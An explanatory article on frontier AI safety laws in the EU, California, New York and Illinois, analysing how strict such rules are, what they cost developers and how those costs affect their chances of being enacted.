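# Strict AI rules, compliance costs and political feasibility

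## What makes an AI rule strict, costly or politically feasible?

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws for companies that build the most capable general AI models. Lawmakers began to consider it seriously in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. They worry mainly about rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack by itself, or escaping its developer's control. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, New York in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and Illinois in July 2026. By December 2026 the US Congress had passed no comparable law.

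Stricter AI rules may protect the public more, but they also tend to cost developers more and attract more opposition. A demanding bill may therefore never become law, and so protect nobody. *Many AI governance proposals have a tradeoff*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, named this the usefulness-feasibility tradeoff.

The words "strict", "costly" and "feasible" each cover several things, though, and two people arguing about the same bill can easily mean different ones.

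### A ladder of obligations

Stringency is how much a rule demands of those it covers. The obligations in AI bills and proposals run roughly in this order, lightest first:

1. Publishing a safety framework: the developer writes down how it finds and limits severe risks, posts the document and follows it.
2. Reporting incidents: the developer tells a public authority, by a deadline, when something has gone seriously wrong.
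3. Required testing: the developer must check its models for dangerous capabilities.
4. Third-party audits: an outside body checks whether the developer follows its safety commitments or the law.
5. Security standards: the developer must protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a level that the law or a regulator sets.
6. Liability for harm: the developer must compensate people whom its model injures.
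7. Approval before release: the developer may not release a model, or in some versions train it, until a regulator permits it. This is also called licensing.
8. A halt to training: nobody may train models above a certain size, either for a fixed period or until some condition holds.

American state AI laws are mostly on the less strict side. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and to describe how they test for catastrophic risk and secure unreleased weights, but it lets them choose the thresholds and the security level (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation). They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York imposes nearly the same duties but gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents. Illinois is stricter. From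 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and it is the first state to impose this duty (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The European Union's law directly requires more safety work. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice gives the details, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

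Almost no AI rules reach the strictest levels. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed too high a risk, but legislators removed that ban. Such a ban is milder than an approval rule, because the developer judges the risk and no regulator has to sign off first. In spring 2026 the White House considered a government review of the most capable models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme. Among the nine frameworks that CSIS compared, the closest to a halt was a provision for shutting a model down completely in SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that provision.

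The order of the ladder is only a rule of thumb. An audit, for example, can be no stricter than the rule it checks. The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and on the developer's internal controls, so a company that faithfully follows an undemanding framework could presumably get a clean report. Liability is even harder to place, because it may cost a developer little beyond insurance for years and then, after one disaster, more than all the other rungs combined.

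### Coverage, precision and penalties

Two laws on the same rung can differ greatly in who must obey them. The American laws, in California and New York, apply to developers of frontier models, defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (additions, multiplications and the like). Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller companies that train frontier models only have to publish a short report on each model and report incidents.

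It is hard to say how many companies that is. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above the threshold, and concluded that the law would in practice cover two companies, OpenAI and xAI. The higher figure is probably closer, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing went into a model if its developer doesn't publish the number, and the legal definition also includes a company that has started a big enough training run without finishing it.

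The European Union sets lower thresholds. Basic duties start at 10^23 operations for a general-purpose AI model, the EU's legal term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. Heavier duties start at 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold, and Epoch AI's list had about 18 models above that point. European regulators can also apply the heavier duties to a smaller model if they consider it risky enough. The EU rules also cover more kinds of harm. The three American state laws address catastrophes, meaning single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. European developers must also consider harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

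A rule's strictness also depends on how precisely it defines the duty. A vague duty is lenient if developers can decide what it requires, but risky if a prosecutor or judge decides afterwards. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis (2025), SB 53 sets no particular standard for what a framework must contain and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. That makes the duty easy to meet. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she objected that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

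Penalties are the easiest dimension to measure. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company right at the $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. Several violations would add up, and a public lawsuit by a state attorney general also does damage, but the fines alone are unlikely to change what a large developer does.

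Legislators can soften a bill without removing any of its requirements. As SB 53 went through the legislature, they did remove one, an audit duty that would have begun in 2030. But they also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and neither change would appear in a list of what the law requires.

### Five kinds of compliance cost

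Compliance cost is what a company spends or gives up because of a rule, beyond what it would have done anyway. According to Brookings, much of SB 53 writes into law practices that the major companies already say they follow. The law lets a developer that already publishes a long technical document with each model include the required information there. Its extra cost is close to nothing, while a rival that publishes little would have to start from scratch.

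The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls compliance costs a key component of the cost of regulation and publishes guidance for officials on estimating them. It helps to separate AI developers' compliance costs into five kinds.

Paperwork is the most visible compliance cost. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework every year, publish and justify any material change within 30 days, issue a report with each new model, and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. New York also requires a filing every two years about who owns the company. New York and Illinois can also charge large developers for the cost of running their programs.

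Companies spend more on testing and staff as their duties become more substantive. They have to design and run tests, fix the problems they find and keep the model weights secure. The tests also take computing power that the company could use for something else. Handling employees' safety concerns requires staff too. California requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for these concerns and to send monthly updates on the investigation to whoever used it.

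Outside auditors charge fees and take up the time of the company's engineers, who have to give them access and answer their questions. Auditors are also in short supply. When SB 53 still required audits, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection postponed the requirement to 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. Illinois has allowed about 18 months from signature. If few firms can do the work competently by 2028, developers will pay more for it or get worse audits.

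Revenue lost to delay could be the largest cost of a strict rule. SB 53 causes almost no delay, since a developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model. Under an approval rule, a finished model would earn nothing until the regulator decided. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than California's maximum fine for one violation. A late release would lose the company only part of that, because older models keep selling, but the loss from waiting a few months while competitors release their models could easily outweigh every other cost in this list.

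Legal exposure covers fines, damages, legal fees and the caution they produce. New York's law keeps exposure low by barring private lawsuits under the act, so only the state can enforce it. In California and New York, a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. This works against the laws' purpose, because each extra promise is another way to break the law, which gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep promises modest.

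### Passing a law and keeping it

Political feasibility is the chance that a proposal is enacted and stays in force in roughly its proposed form. This definition is stricter than the one in *Many AI governance proposals have a tradeoff*, where feasibility is just the likelihood that someone implements the proposal. We include "roughly its proposed form" because bills often change before they pass. SB 53 became law, but that is weak evidence about the prospects of a version with audits and a $10 million penalty, which the legislature considered but did not keep.

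A bill has to pass a series of veto points, which are people or bodies whose refusal is enough to stop it. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the idea in the 1990s, in *Decision Making in Political Systems* and later work, using the term "veto player" for someone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In an American state, the veto points are usually the committees that handle the bill, the two chambers and the governor, whose veto stands unless a large majority of legislators overrides it. The more veto points there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes can pass them all. They also protect a law once it is in force, because a repeal has to pass them too.

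State laws are also vulnerable to preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Preemption can end a state's AI law without a vote in that state's legislature. SB 53 contains a clause acknowledging this, and it also overrides newer city and county rules on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a proposal that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in June 2026.

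A bill's political feasibility is its chance of passing multiplied by its chance of lasting once passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill has a 40 percent chance of passing roughly as written and a 50 percent chance of lasting if it does. Its political feasibility is 20 percent. A milder bill with a 60 percent chance of passing and a 90 percent chance of lasting has a feasibility of 54 percent. The milder bill is nearly three times as feasible, although it is only one and a half times as likely to pass.

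New York's RAISE Act shows that the two hurdles can be hard to separate. The legislature passed the act in June 2025 with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that cut those figures to $1 million and $3 million. The amendments also replaced a computing test for large developers with the $500 million revenue line and delayed enforcement until January 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Hochul had already agreed the changes with legislators when she signed the act in December, after what Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, describes as pressure from the technology industry. It is therefore probably more accurate to treat the cuts as a condition of her signature than as a later weakening of the law,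 and to count the stricter version as a bill that failed to win the governor's approval.

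## Why would a costly rule be less likely to pass?

The LessWrong essay that named the usefulness-feasibility tradeoff gives the example of an AI company that has to choose between two safety standards. Under one, an outside organisation audits the company intensively every quarter, and the company may not start a training run above a certain size until it has shown strong evidence that the run is safe. Under the other, the company audits itself, with considerable freedom over how, and tells an outside organisation only if its own staff find something they consider dangerous. The outside audits would do more to prevent a catastrophe, but the company would rather audit itself because that costs less.

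The writers called this a simple idea and expected little disagreement, but they allowed for exceptions. Even a purely selfish company has reason to stop thieves from copying its model, so a demanding cybersecurity standard might meet little resistance. Good arguments can make other demanding proposals more acceptable, since many people who run AI companies worry about catastrophes. Those arguments work less well when the standard addresses a different catastrophe from the one they worry about, for instance accidents rather than criminal misuse. Where several bodies write competing standards, the writers expected companies to drift towards the least demanding one.

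All of this concerns voluntary standards. One commenter under the essay pointed out that legislators have much less reason than companies to care how hard a rule is to meet. They care whether the rule sounds good to the public, and that is only loosely related to its cost or usefulness. Another comment described laws as involving the same tradeoff on a larger scale. A law does more good because it binds every company, but it needs the attention of busy legislators, uses up political capital and may be made worse in the legislature. Neither comment explains why a company's costs would matter to a legislator who doesn't pay them.

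### How a company's costs reach a legislator

The usual explanation starts with the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1965 examined when members of a group will pay for something that benefits them all. For example, defeating a bill benefits every company it would have covered, including those that did nothing to oppose it. Olson argued that one member will pay the full cost if its share of the group's gain exceeds that cost.

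When a rule costs a few companies a lot and benefits many people a little, the companies organise against it, but most of the people who would benefit don't organise to support it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bill would cost each of five developers $40 million a year and that a lobbying campaign to kill it costs $10 million. Any one developer would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign. If the bill is worth $2 a year to each of 300 million people, their total gain is $600 million, three times what the companies would lose, but a citizen who paid for a rival campaign would spend $10 million to get $2 a year back. Frontier AI fits this pattern well because it has so few large developers.

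In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained why legislators listen to such groups. A party needs votes and money, and an industry can supply both to it or to an opponent. Voters seldom get to judge one policy at a time, and few find it worth learning about a rule that affects them only slightly. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries therefore makes ten determined opponents and gets little thanks from voters. Stigler concluded that the political system carries out the strong preferences of majorities and much of what minorities strongly want, but ignores the weak preferences of both. This only partly answers the LessWrong commenter. Legislators may not care about compliance costs as such, but they notice who gets politically involved, which includes the public when it feels strongly.

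Stigler had some evidence that organised interests affect how strict a rule is, as well as whether it passes. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Limits were looser in states with many farm trucks and in states where railways mostly carried freight over long distances, on which trucks could hardly compete. These interests and road quality together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

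The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982), a review of the book in which Wilson set out this scheme, lists the four kinds of politics that result. The examples below are from a Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
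|---|---|---|
| **A few pay** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Many pay** | Client politics (rivers and harbours projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

A frontier AI law is mostly like a law that closes loopholes, in that a few companies pay for it and everyone's risk of a disaster falls slightly. Such laws usually need a political entrepreneur, someone who gets a scattered public to care enough to frighten legislators.

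American environmental law shows that costly rules can pass despite organised opposition. *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), by the political scientist R. Shep Melnick, describes how Congress passed laws that charged a few well-organised polluters for everybody's clean air, and how companies spent enormous sums on pollution control. By Olson's logic, such laws should hardly exist. In one 1989 poll, about 70 percent of Americans agreed that environmental standards could not be too high and that improvements must continue regardless of cost. Advocates found ways to turn that sentiment into pressure with little effort. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader never organised consumers, which would have been nearly impossible. He labelled votes in Congress as for or against them, and relied on journalists and rival candidates to use the labels. Environmental groups copied him with a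 "Dirty Dozen" list of the legislators with the worst records. Progress was still slow, as nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amendments to the Clean Air Act but none passed them until 1990.

Wilson assumes in his table that people know who will pay. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whose objection DeLong repeats, asked what happens when nobody knows, which is common. AI comes close to that case, because a developer might absorb the cost of a rule, charge its customers more or withhold a product, and estimates of the risk of disaster vary enormously. Much of the argument over a bill will therefore be about who bears its costs. Opponents benefit from convincing start-ups, universities and ordinary users that the bill will affect them, because they then have the support of many voters as well as the money of a few large companies.

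### One refusal is enough

A bill's opponents also need to win at only one of the veto points it must pass. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines the winset as the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the present law. When the winset is small, no large change can pass.

In a simple model, bills lie on a scale from 0 (no law) to 10 (a halt to training), and everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own favourite point. Suppose the lower chamber's favourite point is 6, the upper chamber's is 5 and the governor's is 2. The governor will sign anything below 4, because a bill at 4 is exactly as far from the governor's favourite point as no law is. Both chambers would accept much stricter bills, but a bill at 5 fails because the governor prefers no law. A sponsor who knows this will propose something just under 4.

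The least willing veto player thus sets the limit, at twice that player's favourite point. Adding another veto player changes nothing if its favourite point lies between those of the others. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". In the example, adding a committee at 3 would not change the limit, but adding one at 1 would halve it to 2. Lobbyists could also halve the limit by moving the governor from 2 to 1, without persuading anyone else. A disaster could raise the limit quickly. If it moved the governor from 2 to 3, the limit would rise from 4 to 6, and the bill at 5 would pass.

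Real bills have many parts, so a sponsor can sometimes trade a lower fine for a stricter audit, but the basic reasoning still applies. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) used this reasoning to explain why President Bill Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes were possible afterwards.

If everyone's preferences were public, any bill below the limit would be certain to pass and any bill above it certain to fail. In practice, sponsors have to guess where the limit is, and a stricter bill is more likely to exceed it. This is probably the best reason to expect the chance of passage to fall as stringency rises. Compliance cost matters here only to the extent that it makes the least willing player even less willing to accept the bill.

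### Weighing the benefit against the chance of passing

A sponsor has to set this falling chance against the greater benefit of a stricter law. Let s be the stringency of a bill, P(s) its chance of passing, B(s) the benefit if it passes, and F the value of a failed attempt. The expected value of proposing the bill is then

V(s) = P(s)B(s) + (1 − P(s))F.

Suppose first that a failed bill achieves nothing, so that F = 0 and the value is P times B. Making the bill slightly stricter then raises this value if B rises by a larger percentage than P falls. In calculus notation, the condition is B′/B > −P′/P. For example, a change that adds 5 percent to the benefit and cuts the chance of passing by 3 percent, say from 50 percent to 48.5 percent, is worth making.

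For larger steps, comparing the products directly is easier. The figures in this example are invented. The last two columns show the values after a serious AI incident has made the two more demanding bills easier to pass.

| Bill | Benefit if passed | Chance before | Value before | Chance after | Value after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mild | 10 | 0.60 | 6 | 0.60 | 6 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.40 | 12 |
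| Strict | 100 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.15 | 15 |

Before the incident, the middle bill has the highest expected benefit. It would bring three times the benefit of the mild bill and is half as likely to pass. The strict bill would bring slightly more than three times the benefit of the middle bill, but it is only a sixth as likely to pass. After the incident, the strict bill is more than a third as likely to pass as the middle bill, so its expected benefit is higher.

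Even then, the strict bill would fail 85 times out of 100, leaving a sponsor who follows the formula with nothing. That risk may be tolerable for a movement that can try again in other states or years, but much less so for one that expects a single opportunity.

The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Before the incident, the strict bill would match the middle one if its chance of passing were 9 percent instead of 5. Probably no one can reliably tell a 5 percent chance from a 9 percent chance for a single bill, and the benefits are even harder to estimate. The formula is therefore more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it. Two people who favour different bills can use it to find out whether they disagree about the bills' chances of passing or about how much the stricter bill would protect.

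F need not be zero, either. Supporters can lose goodwill when a bill fails, which makes F negative, but the attempt can also leave behind a coalition, a drafted text or a milder law. A milder law counts toward F because P covers only passage in roughly the proposed form. By this definition, New York's original RAISE Act failed, but the attempt still had value because a milder version became law.

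A small positive F can change the order. If F is the same for all three bills, any value above about 1.8 puts the strict bill ahead of the mild one before the incident, because the strict bill nearly always fails and so nearly always earns the sponsor F. For the strict bill to overtake the middle one, F would have to be above 16, which is more than the mild bill is worth when it passes. A sponsor would therefore have to believe that losing is very valuable to choose the strict bill for this reason.

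### When a stricter bill is no harder to pass

So far P has only fallen as s rises. That may be wrong for lenient bills, because a bill can be too weak to keep its own supporters. Veto-player theory assumes that legislators accept anything they prefer to the present law, but some reject such bills. The political scientists Laurel Harbridge-Yong, Sarah Anderson and Daniel Butler asked 257 state legislators about a hypothetical gas tax that would move policy halfway to the level each of them preferred. According to Northwestern IPR's *Why Do Legislators Reject ‘Half-Loaf’ Compromises?* (2020), 23 percent rejected it, and one of the best predictors was fear that primary voters would punish them for compromising. Politicians may also hold out for tactical reasons. Gilmour explains in *Strategic Disagreement* that they worry accepting part of what they want now will make it harder to get the rest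 later.

A hypothetical vote on a gas tax is weak evidence about AI bills, but the effect would not have to be large to matter. Suppose 60 members of a 100-seat chamber want an AI law. If 23 percent of them rejected a weak bill, about 46 would remain, and the bill would need votes from members who didn't want a law. A weak bill can also lose supporters outside the chamber, as Anthropic found in October 2026 when safety advocates criticised its draft federal bill as too weak. If adding a duty gains more supporters than it loses, the stricter bill is both more useful and more feasible.

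There may be no tradeoff for some individual measures either. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that certain policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They want governments to avoid overregulation for now while building the ability to regulate competently later. If they are right, adding such measures to a bill raises B and gives developers little new reason to fight it. Companies could still object to what a more capable government might do afterwards.

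A bill's expected compliance cost can understate the resistance to it, because opponents also consider how the rules might expand later. Dean Ball, a critic of California's SB 1047, worried mostly about what its new agency would become. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, he imagines parents starting to replace public schools with AI tutors. Teachers' unions press the legislature, the legislature pressures the agency, and an office set up to prevent catastrophes begins to police AI in education. He noted that SB 1047 would have let the agency change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models on its own. Someone who finds this story plausible will oppose a bill with light duties and a powerful regulator more fiercely than one with heavier duties written into the statute. One reader shared these fears but drew the opposite lesson, preferring minimal rules now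 to whatever a legislature might pass in a panic after a scandal. So a mild bill can attract a few votes even from people who dislike regulation.

Large companies sometimes want strict rules. Stigler's best-known claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Later writers call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in the article. He thought established firms most want protection from newcomers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. He accepted that some rules burden the industries they cover, but considered them exceptional.

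That goes too far, as a critic on the economics site ProMarket argues, and the environmental laws are a counterexample. The economist Sam Peltzman's weaker version is easier to defend. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), even a rule that improves health or safety on balance can favour large firms, because they bear its fixed costs more easily. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which is much harder for a small innovator than for an established firm. The Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 made banks safer but drove many smaller ones out of business.

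Fixed compliance costs also weigh more heavily on smaller AI developers. A duty that costs $20 million a year takes 4 percent of revenue from a developer with $500 million, and 0.2 percent from one with $10 billion. The larger company might accept that expense if it held back a rival. California and New York have largely removed this motive by exempting smaller developers from most duties. The motive would be stronger under an approval rule, since the regulator could also keep newcomers out. But the regulator would also delay the established company's own models, which could cost the company far more than it would gain from weaker competition. So the theory gives a reason to expect some large developers to tolerate strict rules, but it doesn't show that they would benefit overall.

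Sponsors can also look for allies outside the regulated industry. Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful groups oppose a rule in the public interest, the best strategy is sometimes to recruit other private interests to support it. An audit requirement could do this for AI, because auditors would earn fees from it. In Wilson's terms, some of the benefits would then go to a small group, which would have a reason to lobby for the bill. These allies would be weak at present, since the AI auditing industry is still small.

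Melnick calls such alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", the economist Bruce Yandle's term for the two groups that gain when the law bans shops from selling alcohol on Sundays. Melnick thinks the bootleggers are usually the junior partners. American makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, were slow to endorse the treaty against CFCs. They did so once they saw a profit in it, and Congress later taxed the windfall away. A company's gain from a rule is therefore poor evidence that the company got it passed.

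Such allies may also want changes to the bill. In 1977 environmentalists joined eastern producers of high-sulphur coal to support requiring power stations to clean their exhaust gases with scrubbers. The alliance succeeded, but Melnick, citing a study by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, describes the result as worse for both the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives. In the formula, the coal producers raised P and lowered B.

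## What would compliance cost a large AI developer, and how is that estimated?

The examples above used invented compliance costs of $20 million or $40 million a year for each developer. Published estimates for real AI rules are much lower. Three give enough detail to check: one from 2023 for a European draft, one from 2024 for a US reporting rule, and one from 2025 for New York's RAISE Act. They range from about $34,000 a year to about $1.5 million per model. None includes the cost of delayed releases, stronger security or liability, so they probably cover the cheaper part of complying with a strict law.

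### Hours times wages, minus what the company does already

An analyst who wants to price a rule usually starts with a list of the tasks it creates. The analyst estimates how many hours each task will take, multiplies by the wages of the people who would do it, and adds any fees for outside experts. Then the analyst subtracts whatever the company would have spent on the same work without the rule:

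added cost = (hours × hourly wage) + outside services − cost of what the company does already.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a safety report takes 400 hours of work at $100 an hour and a $60,000 outside evaluation, for a full cost of $100,000. A developer that already does 300 of those hours of work and pays for the evaluation would have an added cost of $10,000, while a developer that does neither would have an added cost of $100,000.

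US federal agencies routinely make estimates like this because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires one whenever they collect information from the public. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which advises Congress, the burden depends on how many people or companies must respond, how often, and how long each response takes. Agencies usually state the result in "burden hours" and are then supposed to convert it into dollars.

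Estimates of compliance costs depend heavily on the assumed wage. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a California estimate for new privacy rules that require businesses to assess certain risks. The state's economists expected the assessment to take 120 hours in the first year. They used an hourly wage of $56.40, the average of the wages for an office worker ($25.91), a compliance officer ($42.67) and a lawyer ($100.61), which gives $6,768 per business. But many small businesses would hire a consultant, and Rinehart found that cybersecurity consultants typically charge $148 an hour. At that rate, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760.

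Subtracting the cost of what the company already does is the hardest step, because nobody can observe what it would have done without the rule. Developers that already publish what SB 53 requires satisfy its disclosure duty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The duty therefore adds almost nothing to their costs today. But it also removes their option to stop publishing later, and an estimate based on this year's spending leaves out the value of that option.

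Most of the frontier AI laws that CSIS compared share the same core duties, so a developer that has written a framework for California can reuse much of it in New York, and complying with the second law costs less than complying with the first. Estimating the cost of each law separately and adding up the results therefore counts some of the work twice.

### The European draft of 2023

In late 2023, European negotiators were still arguing over whether the AI Act should put binding duties on general-purpose models. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, wanted it to. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of Article 28b, the European Parliament's version of those duties, which the nonprofit considered the most demanding version under negotiation. Article 28b would have required a developer to evaluate its model with help from independent experts, reduce foreseeable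 risks, write extensive technical documentation and run a quality management system (internal procedures for making sure that the work meets the rules).

The table below gives the results in thousands of euros per model. The totals and the internal evaluation figure in the middle row follow from the memo's assumptions.

| Training operations | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
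|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^24 | 363 | 101 | 360 | 824 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | 483 | 138 | 360 | 981 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | 644 | 410 | 360 | 1,414 | 0.07% |

For internal evaluation, The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months, on top of its existing safety testers. Three would be operations or legal officers on €200,000 a year. The other two would be researchers who attack a model to find its weaknesses, on about €425,000 a year, the highest salary it could find in a job advertisement from Anthropic. It assumed that the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training computation, so a 10^26 model would need a little over five months.

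Outside evaluators would charge $3,000 a day and work ten days a month. Most models would need one month, and a 10^26 model three. The developer would also have to assign one and a half employees to help the evaluators, and pay €30,000 in other fees. The Future Society then assumed that one in ten of the smallest models would fail the first evaluation and need a second, rising to nine in ten of the largest. A single evaluation of a 10^26 model would cost about €216,000, and the developer would pay for 1.9 of them on average, which gives the €410,000 in the table.

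The flat €360,000 comes from the European Commission's 2021 study of the AI Act, which estimated about €330,000 for a quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for documentation. Those figures were for companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as medical or hiring tools, rather than general-purpose models. The Future Society reasoned that general-purpose models are more complicated but that Article 28b required less, and assumed the two differences cancelled out.

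Most of these assumptions push the estimated cost up. For instance, the estimate uses San Francisco salaries, which are two to three times European ones. The percentages are low mainly because The Future Society divided the compliance cost by the investment in each model. From the smallest model to the largest, the compliance cost rises by a factor of 1.7, while the investment rises by a factor of 33, from €61 million to almost €2 billion.

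That investment figure includes the full purchase price of the hardware. For GPT-4, the OpenAI model that was then the most capable available, the figure was based on 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, plus networking equipment, staff and electricity. A developer can use the same chips for its next model or to serve customers, so charging them all to one model makes the compliance share look smaller. The Future Society defended this by arguing that money for hardware is the real constraint on developers, and that cloud companies often can't rent out a large enough cluster. *SB 53 FAQs*, written in 2025 about an earlier draft of the California law, cites expert estimates that one training run at the 10^26 threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If we take $80 million, the same €1.4 million (about $1.5 million) is 1.9 percent of the cost of the run instead of 0.07 percent.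 Both percentages are correct. An investor can use the 0.07 percent figure to see how much the rule adds to the cost of becoming a frontier developer, while an existing developer can use the 1.9 percent figure to see how much it adds to the cost of one more model.

A more serious weakness is that The Future Society estimated the cost of evaluating a model but not of fixing it. Article 28b would have required appropriate safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life. The memo assumes that up to 90 percent of the largest models would fail their first evaluation, but the only cost it includes for failing is a second evaluation. Fixing a model so that it passes could cost far more than both evaluations together.

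The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. The much-quoted 1.34 percent describes a model that would normally not face the heavier duties in the AI Act as adopted. In December 2023 The Future Society knew of no model above 10^26 FLOP and only two above 10^25, one of them unconfirmed, far fewer than Epoch AI listed in May 2026. The €2 billion figure was therefore a projection for a kind of model that nobody was known to have built. Developers now build such models on hardware they also use for other work.

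It is harder to tell how evaluation prices have changed. In 2023 there was hardly a market, because academics and nonprofits did most outside evaluations, so The Future Society had to base its estimates on the fees for certifying cars, medical devices and construction products. If internal and outside evaluation both cost ten times as much as it assumed, a 10^26 model would cost about €10.9 million to evaluate and document. That would still be only about half a percent of The Future Society's investment figure for the model, but more than 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Even at the original prices, a company that released four such models a year and ran one quality system for all of them would pay around $5 million, or 1 percent of the same revenue.

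### The American reporting rule of 2024

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. A company would notify the department of any such activity under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions on topics such as model weight security and safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

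In its proposal (Federal Register, 2024), the department estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. If all 15 reported, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks' work for one person. The department gave no dollar figure. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for a lawyer, the cost would be about $33,500 per company and $503,000 in total.

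The department never published the figure of 333 hours that people often treat as its official estimate for each company. If the total is right and only five companies report, each would need 1,000 hours. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrongly called 333 hours the maximum per company, since dividing a fixed total among fewer companies gives each of them more. The department didn't explain its calculation, though, and it may have multiplied an estimate per company by 15, in which case fewer companies would mean a smaller total.

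The Chamber also told the department that 5,000 hours was too low, citing a survey of its members. It pointed out that a company would need input from the people who run its computing infrastructure, build its models, test them, forecast customer demand and give legal advice. The objection is reasonable because coordinating five teams can take longer than writing the report. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, argued that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work and asked for reports once or twice a year instead of every quarter. The software industry's association, SIIA (2024), also objected to quarterly reports. Neither the Chamber nor CCIA gave its own estimate, although their members were in the best position to make one.

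Rinehart cites an estimate from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. She told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $100.61 an hour, that is about 5,700 to 8,100 hours per company, more than the department expected from the entire industry. Her company doesn't train frontier models, so it is hard to see what she based the estimate on.

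Nobody found out who was right. The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

### Language models read the RAISE Act

Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that tends to favour light regulation. In June 2025, before New York amended the RAISE Act, he asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) gives a range of 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. He describes the first-year burden as roughly one full-time employee.

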